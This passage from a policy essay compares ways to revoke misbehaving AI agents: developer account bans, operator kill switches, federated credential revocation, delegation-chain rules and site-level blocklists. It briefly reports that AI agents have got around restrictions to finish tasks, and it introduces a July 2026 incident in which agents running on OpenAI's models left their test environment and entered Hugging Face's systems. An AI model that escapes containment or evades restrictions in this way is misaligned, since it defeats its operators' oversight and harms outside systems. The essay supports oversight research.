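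Nadella doesn't name the authorised person, but the argument supports giving authority to the operator rather than the developer. Nadella wants to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it", and says that a model provider's assurances don't relieve the company using the model of responsibility. Microsoft sells identity and cloud services that provide such controls, so it stands to gain if other companies agree. The argument is still a good one, because an operator that relies entirely on the developer to stop an agent has no protection if the developer is slow or makes a mistake.

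### Will a company stop its own product?

Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act expect companies to delay because a shutdown costs them money, but for most agents the cost is small. A developer that closes the travel company's account loses one customer's fees, and Anthropic's millions of bans suggest that it doesn't deliberate long over individual accounts.

The operator has its own financial reason to act quickly. Under Anthropic's terms, a customer is responsible for everything that happens under its account. If outsiders bring claims against Anthropic over use that broke the usage policy, the customer has to defend Anthropic and pay any damages a court awards. The longer the travel company lets its agent buy tickets with stolen cards, the more it could owe.

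This answer is less convincing when the customer is very large, or when the fault lies in the model and fixing it means withdrawing a product that brings in much of the developer's revenue. It also fails when one company is both developer and operator, as OpenAI was in the Hugging Face intrusion, because no second company can stop the agent. These cases justify letting the government overrule a company that won't act, but they don't justify making a company wait for the government when it is willing to suspend an account immediately.

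### Models that run on someone else's machine

The developer of an open-weight model may be unable to switch off an agent that uses it, because the agent sends its requests to a machine that the operator controls. The agent needs no access key from the developer, who may not know that it exists. The developer can stop offering the download, but existing copies will still work. If the operator has broken the licence, the developer can sue, but a lawsuit won't stop the agent right away. Some developers also run their open-weight models as a paid service and can close accounts there, but a customer who loses an account can switch to a downloaded copy of the same model.

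The operator's controls don't have this weakness, because an identity provider can withdraw an agent's tokens whichever model the agent uses. Nadella would apply the same precautions to open-weight and closed models. An honest operator may even find an open-weight agent easier to stop, because the model also runs on the operator's own machine. But if the operator is a criminal or has lost control of the machine, neither the developer nor the operator will stop the agent, and the host, the payment company and the airline would have to do it.

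Developers can make this problem worse by revoking access carelessly. After Anthropic cut off Belo, many commenters suggested that Belo should run its own models, Tom's Hardware reports. According to the article, this means running one's own infrastructure and giving up a better model, at least for programming and automation. But every mistaken ban gives operators more reason to leave, and once an operator has left, the developer can no longer stop its agent if it does something dangerous.

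### Cutting off competitors

A developer can use the same power to cut off a competitor. In 2025, Anthropic restricted two companies' access for reasons unrelated to any dangerous agent.

The first was Windsurf, which makes an AI coding tool. In June 2025, Windsurf said that Anthropic had withdrawn nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for several Claude models with less than five days' notice, although Windsurf wanted to keep paying for it. News outlets had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, told TechCrunch that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to reserve it for lasting customers. Windsurf's users could still reach Claude with their own API keys. The sale to OpenAI fell through, and Windsurf regained access in July, when Cognition bought the company.

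In August 2025, WIRED reported that Anthropic had revoked OpenAI's access to Claude. Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had violated its terms by using its coding tool, Claude Code, ahead of the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that testing rival systems was standard in the industry and helped improve safety. It called the decision disappointing, since Anthropic still had access to OpenAI's models. Anthropic said it would continue to give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

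Anthropic has a reasonable defence in both cases. Businesses can generally choose their customers, computing power was scarce, and both companies could use other models. But the harm grows as more businesses depend on a few developers, and regulators have raised a similar concern about Meta excluding rival chatbots from WhatsApp.

Anthropic's current terms make the problem harder to detect because they allow suspension for competitive reasons as well as safety ones. The company can suspend a customer for breaking the usage policy, for using Claude to build a competing product, or because serving that customer would become materially more expensive. If Anthropic launched a booking agent, it could argue that the travel company was now a competitor and suspend it as quickly as it would a customer committing fraud.

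Developers could fix much of this in their contracts. Anthropic already has to give 30 days' notice when it ends a contract that the customer hasn't breached, and it could give competitors the same notice. A rival could spend those 30 days training a model on Claude's outputs, so an exception would be fair where Anthropic has evidence of copying. Otherwise, it should reserve immediate suspension for agents that threaten harm, and tell the customer which rule it is relying on.

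## The view that credential issuers should honour one another's revocations

Closing the travel company's account with the developer leaves the company's AI agent with its payment credential and its airline and hotel logins. Under a federated model, the agent would lose all of them once one issuer caught it doing harm, and nobody would need control over every agent.

### The case for shared revocation

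*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, finds that current controls work well for an agent that uses several tools inside one company, where a single identity provider governs them all. They leave large gaps when the agent moves between companies, as the travel agent does on every booking.

Issuers also see different evidence. A payment company can recognise a stolen card, while an airline sees only an ordinary purchase. If the airline honours the payment company's revocation, it can act on evidence it could not have gathered itself. The method also works on agents built on open-weight models, as an operator's own controls do.

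To join such a system, the travel company would apply to an issuer. The issuer would check that the company exists and runs the agent, then sign a credential for the agent. Airlines and hotels would accept credentials only from issuers on an agreed list. If the issuer later revoked the credential, it would publish the change where every site could look it up, or send each site a notice. Other issuers in the agreement would then withdraw any credentials they had issued to the agent.

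That last step works only if the issuers can tell that they are dealing with the same agent, and many agents exist for just a few seconds. In *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci, Caballero and colleagues warn that a malicious operator can start a new agent that behaves the same way. The issuers then need to know who runs the agent, and they may have to revoke everything that operator holds.

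### What an agent's certificate would contain

*X.509 Certificate Profile for Autonomous AI Agent Identity* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a credential that names the operator. It would add a block of information about the agent to X.509, the certificate format that secure websites already use. The block would state which organisation is accountable for the agent, what actions the agent may take, its trust level from 0 to 4, and how many further layers of agents it may empower. An agent would need level 3 to make payments. At level 4 it could also take actions such as deleting data, but a person would have to approve each one.

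Before letting the travel agent buy a ticket, an airline would check that its certificate was still valid and allowed purchases. Sharif recommends checking for revocation at every interaction, because a fast agent can do a lot of damage between checks. Issuers should update their answers to these checks within 60 seconds of revoking a certificate.

The certificate could also include the address of a kill switch. A signed request to that address would make the platform running the agent halt it immediately. The agent could never resume under the same certificate, so the switch can't be used for a temporary suspension. If the platform can't reach the address, it must treat the agent as revoked. This default is cautious, but it would let an attacker stop agents by taking the address offline. The draft requires a signature from the "invoking principal" without listing who qualifies, so whoever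 adopts it must decide who has the authority to use the switch.

Adopting the format would not by itself create a federation. Software that doesn't recognise the new block would accept the certificate and ignore the block. Issuers would not have to check that the listed permissions made sense. A site would have to disregard another organisation's claims about an agent's trust level or permissions unless the two had explicitly arranged to rely on them.

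X.509 is a long-established standard, but Sharif's addition to it is an individual's draft, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that writes many of the internet's technical standards. No IETF working group backed the version of July 31, 2026, which expires in January 2027.

### Publishing or pushing a revocation

A status list is an efficient way to publish revocations. *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) describes a design in which each credential carries a number that gives its position in a list of bits. The issuer signs and publishes the list, and a site downloads it and reads the bits at the credential's position. Two bits per credential can distinguish valid, revoked and suspended, so a list covering a million agents would take about 250 kilobytes before compression.

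The list also protects privacy. If the airline asked the issuer about one agent, the issuer would learn where that agent was shopping, but downloading the status of a million agents reveals very little. However, the airline may miss a revocation until it next downloads the list.

An IETF working group produced this specification, which is much closer to becoming a standard than Sharif's draft is. In November 2026, it was with the editors who prepare IETF documents for publication. It covers credentials in general. Looker and colleagues deliberately leave out how a site should decide which issuers to trust.

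Issuers can also push a notice to sites without waiting for them to check. In September 2025, the OpenID Foundation (2025) approved three specifications for this as final industry standards. The Shared Signals Framework covers the delivery of security events between systems in real time. The other two, CAEP and RISC, define notices about changes to login sessions and to accounts. A further profile, meant to help different companies' CAEP products work together, is not final. In September 2026, its working group withdrew it to make changes, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026).

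The airline learns from a notice that something has happened, but the members' agreement has to specify whether the airline must act on it. South also describes OpenID Provider Commands, a newer protocol that lets an identity provider instruct a site to end a particular account's session. Commands would make revocation more uniform, but they would take away the airline's chance to notice a mistake.

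### Why delegation chains make this harder

The travel agent may hand the hotel search to a specialist agent, which may hand currency conversion to an agent at another company. Each grant adds a link to the delegation chain. If the customer withdraws the travel agent's permission, the agents further down the chain should lose any permissions they received through it. South calls the problem of ensuring this "largely unsolved".

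How hard it is to revoke permissions depends on how agents pass them on. In token exchange, the travel agent asks the issuer for a second, narrower token to give to the hotel agent. The issuer knows about both tokens and can cancel them, but the agents have to contact it at every step, which slows them down. Some newer tokens let the holder make a narrower version without contacting anyone. The travel agent could turn a $1,200 token into a $600 token for hotels only, and the hotel agent could divide it again. The issuer may not know that these versions exist, and South finds no clear way to get a revocation to all of them immediately.

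Because of this delay, South recommends limiting how many times an agent can use a credential. A payment credential good for two purchases would cover the Lisbon flight and hotel, and if a revocation arrived late, the customer could lose no more than those two payments. An expiry time gives less protection, since a fast agent can buy a lot in five minutes. But if several sites accept the same credential, they need a shared count of its uses, or the agent could use its full allowance at each one.

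South also distinguishes revoking an agent's access from removing its identity. If an attacker has taken over the hotel agent, cancelling its current token may leave its registration intact for the attacker to use later. The organisation that runs the agent should delete the registration and tell every other organisation to remove the agent from its access lists.

Sharif would limit the length of chains to keep them manageable, and suggests a default of two or three further layers. Bucci and colleagues think such limits make systems less secure. An agent that can't delegate may share its own credential with a helper, or pass on the helper's requests as if they were its own. The records then show only the first agent, and nobody can cut off the helper separately. This objection is especially strong for AI agents, which have got around restrictions before to finish a task. Bucci and colleagues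 would let agents delegate but make each delegation separately revocable, with a responsible party for every link. The airline could then hold the travel company responsible without knowing everyone in the chain, and the travel company could trace the fault to the hotel agent's operator.

### Which agents should stop

Revoking everything further down a delegation chain can stop agents that still have permission from someone else. In *VERA*, Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026) work out which agents should lose access when someone withdraws one delegation.

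Suppose the travel company authorises a flight agent and a hotel agent, and both authorise the same payment agent to charge the customer's card. The payment agent then authorises a currency agent at another company. If the travel company withdraws the flight agent's delegation to the payment agent, the payment and currency agents should both keep working, because the hotel agent's authorisation still stands. But if the hotel agent had never authorised the payment agent, the payment and currency agents should both stop.

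Liu and colleagues define the set of agents that should stop as:

reach(G) − reach(G − e)

Here G is the network of all delegations and e is the withdrawn delegation. The set reach(G) contains every agent that an unbroken chain of valid delegations connects to a trusted starting point, here the travel company. When the payment agent has two parents, the withdrawal leaves the same agents reachable, so the difference is empty and no agent stops. When it has only one parent, the payment and currency agents become unreachable and stop.

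Two simpler rules give the wrong result. The first revokes the payment agent and everything below it, which would interrupt the hotel booking unnecessarily. The second follows the chain only inside the organisation that started the revocation. If the payment agent's only route disappeared, this rule would stop the payment agent but not the currency agent, which belongs to another company.

Liu and colleagues tested these rules on 25 workflows built with LangGraph, a tool for connecting agents. In 13 of them, at least one agent had several parents, and in 8, an agent was shared across organisations. They then replayed 1,960 withdrawals, each of a single delegation. Revoking everything below gave the right result in 35.7% of cases, and stopping at the organisation's border did so in 49%. The second rule missed agents in all 880 cases where the loss of authority crossed a border. VERA's own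 rule was right every time, but only because it defines the right result. The researchers also designed the workflows themselves, so the percentages don't show how often real agents have several parents.

The most important result for a federation is that issuers acting at the same time have to pool their revocations before they work out who loses access. Suppose one issuer cancels the flight agent's delegation to the payment agent while another cancels the hotel agent's. Each considers only its own decision, sees that the other route is still open and lets the payment agent continue. Both routes have gone, so the agent should stop. In random networks, combining such separate calculations missed at least one agent about 21% of the time.

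VERA's rule suits the end of a relationship, such as an expired contract, but not an agent that has itself caused harm. If the payment agent has been stealing, a valid delegation from its second parent shouldn't keep it active. Liu and colleagues accept that revoking an agent outright is appropriate in some cases, such as a compromised key. They also assume that one valid route is enough, so an agent that needs two managers' approval would require a different rule. A revocation notice should therefore make clear whether it withdraws one delegation or revokes the agent outright.

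A site can check the result without asking a central service. The organisation behind each parent signs the delegations it grants, and the organisation behind each child signs a list of those it has accepted, so an issuer can't hide a route that is still open. The check took about half a second for a network of 2,000 agents, and a site would run it once per revocation rather than once per purchase. But the site also needs a "federation-signed" roster of every agent with authority, which someone has to sign on the federation's behalf. Liu and colleagues leave out how revocations reach the sites, which is South's biggest worry.

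### Third parties who haven't heard

An operator may still have legal obligations after a revocation that works technically. Suppose the travel company revokes its agent at noon, and five minutes later the agent reserves 20 rooms at a London hotel that has dealt with it before. If the hotel hasn't heard about the revocation, the travel company may still have to pay. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) explain in *Law at the Speed of AI* that under common law, someone who has presented an agent as authorised stays bound to a third party who deals with the agent in good faith and without notice that its authority has ended. They cite an 1879 English case in which a man's insanity ended his agent's authority, but he remained bound to a trader who didn't know. It is uncertain how far courts will apply this rule to software, since Blycha and colleagues also write that an AI agent is not an agent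 in law.

They propose a registry that links every AI agent to a person or company legally responsible for it. Machine-readable contracts would define what the agent may do, and each party's software would check the agent's actions against them. When the travel company revoked the agent, its system would notify the hotel's software and then record the revocation in the registry. Any credentials the agent had passed on would also become invalid. If the hotel missed the notice, it could rely on the old credential only until it expired, so the expiry time would limit how long the travel company was exposed.

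The contracts would also deal with the 20 rooms. The hotel could agree that a revocation counts as notice from the moment the registry records it, and the contract could settle who pays for bookings made before then. A hotel that had promised to check credentials but accepted one that failed the check would find it hard to argue that it had reasonably relied on that credential.

If a hotel has no such contract, legislation would have to determine whether a registry entry counts as notice to everyone, according to Blycha and colleagues. If it does, the loss would move from the company that chose the agent to a business that may never have heard of the registry. That would be fair only if checking the registry were quick and cheap.

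The contracts could also delay a revocation. They may give an operator time to fix a breach, and the system would not let the revocation take effect until that time had passed. This is sensible for a late payment but not for stolen cards. Blycha and colleagues suggest narrowing an agent's permissions where stopping it completely would cause heavy losses, and the same could be done while the operator fixes a breach. The registry is still largely a design. The detailed protocol for checking an agent's authority is unfinished, and simulations of how much harm the system would prevent are still running.

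### When an issuer should refuse to follow

Issuers that honour one another's revocations also spread one another's mistakes. When Anthropic mistakenly banned Belo, Belo lost access to only one developer's models. If every issuer had honoured that decision automatically, Belo's agents could have lost their payment credentials and logins as well. An issuer could also use the system against a competitor, doing much more harm than it could alone.

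Because of these risks, issuers should honour some revocations automatically and not others. If one issuer reports a stolen key or confirmed card fraud, the others should suspend the agent immediately and then look at the evidence. Suspension is the better first response because they can lift it within minutes if the report turns out to be wrong. Issuers should ignore a revocation that follows from an unpaid bill or a commercial dispute, since neither is evidence that the agent is dangerous. Each notice therefore has to give a reason, and an issuer that repeatedly gives false ones should lose the right to have its revocations honoured.

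### Who admits and expels the issuers

Somebody has to decide which issuers are on the agreed list. In a small group, the members can do this themselves. Bucci and colleagues give the example of supply-chain companies, which could keep their own internal rules and adopt a common policy for dealing with one another. A group of airlines, hotels and payment companies could do the same for AI agents that book travel, though an agent the group cut off could keep operating in banking or online retail.

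Larger federations need a third party to establish trust, because agreements between every pair of organisations would be impractical. *OpenID Federation 1.0* (Hedberg, Jones and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. It became a final OpenID specification in February 2026, and the OpenID Foundation reports that developers tested nine implementations together in Amsterdam that month. They were testing whether the software worked together, which is easier to settle than who should run the federation.

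If the third party expels an issuer, every site that follows the list stops accepting all of that issuer's credentials, including those of agents that have done nothing wrong. Browser makers can already do this to the companies that issue web certificates. The third party could also control individual agents indirectly, by telling an issuer on the list to revoke the travel agent or be removed from it. Few issuers would refuse, so the third party would in effect be making the decision.

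Whether this makes it a central authority depends on how easily sites can do without it. An airline that disagrees with an expulsion can keep accepting the issuer's credentials or follow a different list. But if the main payment companies all require the same list, an expelled issuer loses most of its business, even if one airline still accepts its credentials.

Europe divides this power for digital identity. *The Infrastructure of Trust*, an Italian technical document, describes national lists of trusted providers and a European Commission list that points to all of them. A site in one country can use the Commission's list to find the national list it needs. The Commission therefore has a much smaller role than if it approved each provider, although removing a country's list could still cut off every provider on it. The system covers people's credentials, but a federation for AI agents could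 divide the work in the same way.

Blycha and colleagues would have each government run its own registry or accredit an independent one. The registrar would have to be independent of every company that operates AI agents and owe duties to a court or regulator. They haven't settled whether it must also be independent of the companies that run the systems used to revoke agents. A government could replace its registry software, but it would still depend on whoever maintains the underlying protocols and certifies that software follows them. Nooriam, which developed the protocols, currently does both. Blycha and colleagues suggest that an independent standards body could take over, as the IETF did with the encryption protocol that Netscape created for the web.

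A good federation would limit what the list-keeper can do. The list-keeper should publish its conditions for admission and be able to expel an issuer only for breaking them, such as by vouching for operators it never checked or ignoring well-founded reports of fraud. It shouldn't be able to order an issuer to revoke a particular agent's credentials. When it expels an issuer, it should give honest operators time to get credentials elsewhere, unless the issuer's keys have been stolen and nobody can tell its real credentials from forgeries.

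## The view that each website and each user should decide

In the decentralized model, each website and each user decides separately whether an AI agent may act, as United Airlines did when it banned AI agents from booking. Nobody has to keep a list of approved issuers.

### The case for separate decisions

A site can turn an agent away without getting anyone's permission, proving that the agent broke a law, finding out who runs it or persuading an issuer to act. It also has reason to choose carefully, because it bears the loss if it admits a thief and misses a sale if it refuses an honest customer.

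Sites also need different rules. A library may welcome agents that search its catalogue, while a bank may want a person to approve every transfer. A single authority would have to find one rule that suited both or write a long list of exceptions.

A mistaken ban does less damage when other websites don't have to follow it. Suppose a central authority wrongly bans 5% of honest agents, which then lose access to every airline at once. If ten airlines instead decided independently, and each wrongly banned 5% of honest agents, an honest agent would on average lose access to 5% of them. It would almost never lose access to all ten, so the Lisbon customer could fly with another airline.

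This arrangement also has no central control that someone could seize. An intruder in United's systems could block agents only from United. A government that wanted to stop a critic's agent everywhere would have to pressure thousands of sites, and some of them would refuse or go to the press.

### How a site recognises an agent that signs its requests

A site can easily refuse an agent it has recognised. In August 2025, Amazon asked bots from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta to stay away by adding them to the file that lists unwelcome programs. PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute* notes that such instructions are only advisory.

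Web Bot Auth is a proposal for agents to sign their requests so that a site can check which company operates each agent. Engineers at Cloudflare, which shields websites from unwanted traffic, started the proposal, and an IETF working group took up the subject in 2025. The travel company would generate a pair of keys and publish the public one at a standard address on its website. Whenever its agent asked the airline for a page, the agent would send the location of the public key, an expiry time and a signature made with the private key. The airline's server would fetch the public key, verify the signature and look up the airline's policy for that travel company. It could then serve the page, slow the agent down or refuse the request.

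The signature covers the airline's domain name, so a thief who copied the signature couldn't use it at a hotel's site. The airline doesn't need a trusted issuer either, because the travel company's own domain name serves as its identity. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs its requests this way.

As with certificates, the travel company needs to give each agent its own key so that the airline can refuse one agent without stopping every customer's booking.

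Signing is voluntary, and a site can more easily refuse an agent that signs than one that passes for a person using an ordinary browser. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends that organisations use markers such as Web Bot Auth even where nothing enforces them. This is good advice for the web as a whole, but an operator that follows it loses access to any site that bans all agents, which gives operators a reason to hide theirs. Sites could change that incentive by giving signed agents something that unsigned ones don't get, such as faster service or permission to pay.

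### How a user withdraws permission

If the customer gave the travel agent a token for the calendar, they can usually withdraw it easily by removing the agent from the list of programs with access in the calendar provider's account settings. The provider then cancels the agent's access, after the usual delay while old tokens expire. The customer doesn't have to give a reason or get the travel company's agreement.

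A password is harder to withdraw. Amazon says that Muse, the personal agent Meta launched in September 2026, appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta says that whatever a user shares goes into secure storage, where the agent can use it without seeing it. Either way, a customer who wanted to be sure Muse was locked out of their Amazon account would have to change the password and sign out everywhere, which would also lock out any other software that used the same login.

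A customer's decision to stop an agent protects only that customer. A criminal who sends an agent to buy tickets with stolen cards does not want to stop it, so the airline has to block it.

### Public registries and the missing issuer

A site's operator may want to know how an unfamiliar agent behaved elsewhere. ERC-8004, a standard that developers proposed in August 2025 for the Ethereum blockchain, would provide this information without a central record-keeper. A blockchain is a record that many computers maintain together, so that no single one can rewrite it.

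The standard defines three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a numbered token that points to a file describing what the agent does and how to reach it. The reputation registry holds customers' ratings. The validation registry holds the results of checks by outside parties, such as tests of whether an agent did a task correctly.

Under the standard, nobody can delete another party's entry. The owner of an agent's token can change the description or transfer the token to someone else, and customers can withdraw their own ratings. An airline that caught the travel agent using stolen cards could leave a bad rating, but the agent would stay on the register. An operator with a bad record could pay the small fee for a new entry and start again. If a registry's software allows upgrades, however, whoever controls them could change the rules, including the one against deleting other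 parties' entries.

A registry without an editor is hard to capture, but nobody has the authority to remove dangerous entries. Reid and colleagues imagine a purchasing agent that finds a product-comparison tool in a public directory and starts using it. If the tool skews its comparisons or copies the data that passes through it, there is no review board to remove it. AI is also writing many of the tools that agents find this way. Reid and colleagues cite research from the UK's AI Security Institute that found signs of AI authorship in 6% of one common type of tool in early 2025 and 62% a year later.

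Ratings are a weak substitute for an editor because an operator can create many agents that praise one another, easily fooling a site that counts each agent's rating as independent. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents, an average of nearly 90 agents each.

The obvious remedy, tying each agent to a verified person or company, requires someone trustworthy to do the verifying. Reid and colleagues conclude that open networks, where agents meet strangers without common rules, have no widely trusted issuer that could make agents' credentials meaningful. The technical standards are mature, but there is no organisation with the standing and money to do for agents what Let's Encrypt did for websites when it began issuing free certificates automatically. Companies that sell agents can vouch for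 their own, but they have no reason to vouch for one that somebody runs at home. Reid and colleagues think a government-funded standards body might be the best candidate, but none has taken on the job.

Without a central provider that stays in touch with everyone who might check a credential, nobody can reliably announce that it has been revoked. Current systems use credentials that expire quickly. These work better for an agent that books one flight than for one that runs for months.

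These findings count more against a worldwide federation than against separate decisions. Issuers can't honour one another's revocations across the whole web if most agents have no issuer. A site that decides for itself doesn't depend on issuers as much, because it can recognise a returning operator by its domain name and give newcomers very little access. For example, it could let an unknown agent look up fares but require payment before holding a seat. But it can't tell whether a newcomer is an operator it banned last week.

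### What happened with email

Email providers have faced a similar problem for decades. No central authority decides who may send email. Most providers refuse a great deal of spam, and many rely on blocklists from Spamhaus, a nonprofit.

Spamhaus collects evidence partly through spam traps, which are email addresses that no real person uses, so whatever arrives there is probably unwanted. Its investigators also trace the networks that spammers rent. It keeps separate lists for IP addresses that its investigators connect to spammers, computers taken over by malware, and home connections that shouldn't be sending mail directly.

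When a message arrives, the receiving mail server looks up the sender's IP address in one or more of these lists. The result comes back in a fraction of a second and shows which list, if any, the address is on. The server's owner, not Spamhaus, decides in advance whether the server will reject mail from a listed address, put it in the spam folder or deliver it anyway.

Removal from a Spamhaus list is free, but the process depends on the list. The owner of an infected computer can clean it and request removal online, and the address goes back on the list if the problem returns. When investigators have linked an address to a spammer, Spamhaus generally expects the internet provider responsible for the address to deal with the spammer and then request removal. This gives providers a reason to police their own customers, but an innocent business may have to persuade its provider to make the request.

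e360 Insight, an Illinois marketing company, took its listing to court in 2006. It denied sending spam and said that people had agreed to receive its messages. Spamhaus began to defend the case, then withdrew on the ground that an American court had no authority over a British organisation. The court entered judgment against it by default, awarded e360 about $11.7 million and ordered Spamhaus to stop listing the company. When Spamhaus ignored this, e360 asked the judge to order the suspension of its domain name. The judge refused, because a suspension would have stopped all of Spamhaus's lawful work as well.

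In 2007, a federal appeals court upheld the default but threw out the damages and the order, because the lower court hadn't properly examined whether either was justified. The judge then heard evidence on e360's losses and awarded it $27,002. In 2011, the appeals court cut the award to $3, one dollar for each of three claims, because e360 had not proved what the listing cost it.

The result is a poor precedent on whether blocklists are lawful, because the default meant that the courts never ruled on whether the listing was accurate. A second case is more useful to sites that want to refuse AI agents. e360 also sued Comcast, an internet provider that had blocked its mail, and lost in 2008. The judge held that Section 230, the US law that shields online services from many lawsuits, protects a provider that in good faith blocks material it considers objectionable. A court might not extend this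 to agents, since a request to buy a plane ticket isn't obviously "material".

An agent blocklist could work much like Spamhaus's, but it would list domain names from Web Bot Auth instead of IP addresses. It would do little about agents that don't sign their requests.

### When the user agrees and the site doesn't

A customer may want to use an agent at a site that has banned it, which is the dispute in Amazon v. Perplexity. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop for its user. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step. The user's browser carries out those instructions, so Amazon receives requests from the user's computer, not directly from Perplexity.

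Before Perplexity released its Comet assistant, Amazon told the company that its AI products weren't authorised in the store. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's requests, which would have let Amazon identify and block it. Amazon's own attempts to keep Comet out failed, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

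Perplexity answered that the customer chooses the agent. "Your user agent works for you, not for Perplexity, and certainly not for Amazon," it wrote in a statement that Digital Commerce 360 (2025) quoted. It added that companies have no right to discriminate against people because of the AI they use.

The district court sided with Amazon on March 9, 2026. It found that Amazon was likely to win because Amazon had not authorised the access, regardless of what its customers had permitted (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). The preliminary injunction barred Perplexity's assistant from customers' accounts and required the company to destroy data it had collected there (Ticong, *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*, 2026). The injunction never took effect, because the judge delayed it for a week and the Ninth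 Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, then put it on hold during Perplexity's appeal (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, March 17, 2026).

On August 4, the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. The anti-hacking law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the court held that the assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person", so it was the user who accessed Amazon, with the tool's help. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary people criminals for shopping with an AI browser. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*, the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject that reading.

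On September 10, the appeals court denied Amazon's request for another hearing, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint in the district court on September 21. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The August ruling depended heavily on how the assistant communicates with Amazon, so a dispute about the technical facts could matter a great deal.

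Under the August ruling, Amazon can still block the assistant if it can recognise it, and can enforce its terms of service against its own customers. On these facts, though, it can't use the anti-hacking law to make Perplexity obey. The result might be different for an agent that contacted Amazon from its developer's own servers.

Contract law could still give Amazon most of what it wants. Ropes & Gray point to LinkedIn, which failed to stop the data company hiQ under the anti-hacking law but later won on its user agreement. hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban. Amazon's customers have agreed to its conditions, but Amazon would have to show why those conditions, or some other rule, also restrict Perplexity. If it can't, it may have to act against the customers themselves. Commenting on the ruling in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy,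 2026), law professor Eric Goldman fears that people could then face legal trouble for visiting a site without first checking its rules. But he also asks why the law shouldn't support a site that has stated its wishes so clearly.

Amazon has since shown that it can sometimes block an agent without going to court. On September 20 it began blocking Muse, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the agent. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) describes the block as part of a wider fight over who controls the relationship with the customer. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, yet Amazon somehow recognised it, which a family hotel in Lisbon probably couldn't do.

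A purchase needs the consent of both buyer and seller, so each should be able to refuse the agent. The customer can let an agent use the customer's account and money, but can't consent on Amazon's behalf. Amazon's spokesperson was right to say that shopping agents should "operate openly". But Amazon wants them to identify themselves so that it can turn them away, while PPC Land reports that Amazon has tested a feature called Buy For Me that makes purchases on other companies' sites. Amazon would have a stronger case for demanding openness if it published conditions that other agents could meet, and if its own agent accepted refusals from other shops. A very large site's refusal also harms customers much more than a small one's, particularly when the site competes with the agent's developer.

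### A refused agent can try the next site

Critics of separate decisions object that a dangerous agent banned from one site can simply move to another. Separate decisions protect honest agents from one another's mistakes, but they also help thieves. If ten airlines each independently have a 90% chance of catching an agent with a stolen card, the agent still has about a 65% chance of getting past at least one of them. It can also try hundreds of sites in the time a person would need to try two or three.

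Sites often refuse agents for reasons that don't matter to other sites. United doesn't want agents to book its flights, but it loses nothing if they book with an airline that allows them. Theft does concern other sites, and they can reduce the damage by sharing warnings, as email providers do. Sites also depend on some of the same services. If a payment company refuses a stolen card, an agent can't use the card at any airline that uses that company, even though the company has decided only for itself.

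These replies don't cover an agent that breaks into computers. It doesn't need payment or ask for permission, and each new victim has to discover it separately. It can also return under another identity, as Reid and colleagues note, so a warning may not help the next site. To stop it, someone has to reach its operator, its model or the machine it runs on.

### When every site follows the same list

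Sharing warnings raises the opposite objection. If almost every site follows the same blocklist, whoever maintains it can shut an agent out of most of the web, as can whoever maintains a list of approved issuers. A wrong listing can block an honest agent from all ten airlines at once.

Spamhaus used this kind of power in 2007 against nic.at, the organisation that manages Austria's domain names. It had asked nic.at to cancel several names that it linked to criminals running fake bank websites, and nic.at had replied that Austrian law didn't allow this. Spamhaus then put nic.at's mail server on its blocklist for a time, and nic.at later suspended some of the names. Spamhaus may well have been right about the criminals, but it used a list of spammers to put pressure on an organisation that wasn't a spammer, and no court had reviewed the request.

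Defenders of blocklists reply that providers follow Spamhaus because the lists work. A provider can make an exception for a particular sender or switch to another list the same day, which no company could do with a government order. This freedom restrains a list-keeper, because careless listings make customers complain to their email providers, which can then drop the list. It helps the sender less, because the sender has no contract with the list-keeper and would have to persuade each provider separately.

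Sites that adopt a blocklist for agents could keep more of the decision for themselves. They could treat a listing as one piece of evidence, for example by letting a listed agent search for flights but requiring the customer's confirmation before it pays. They could also follow two or three lists from organisations that gather their own evidence, and refuse an agent outright only when more than one has listed it. This would let some bad agents in for longer, which is acceptable when the worst they can do at that site is buy a ticket, but not when they could get into its customer records.

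## Finding the responsible party: the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Blocklists and shutdown orders both have to name someone. All four views depend on somebody being able to find out whose agent is doing the harm, or at least to recognise the agent when it comes back. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models left the environment where the company was testing them and entered Hugging Face's systems. For a week after the intrusion ended, neither company knew that the agents were OpenAI's.

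### What happened and when

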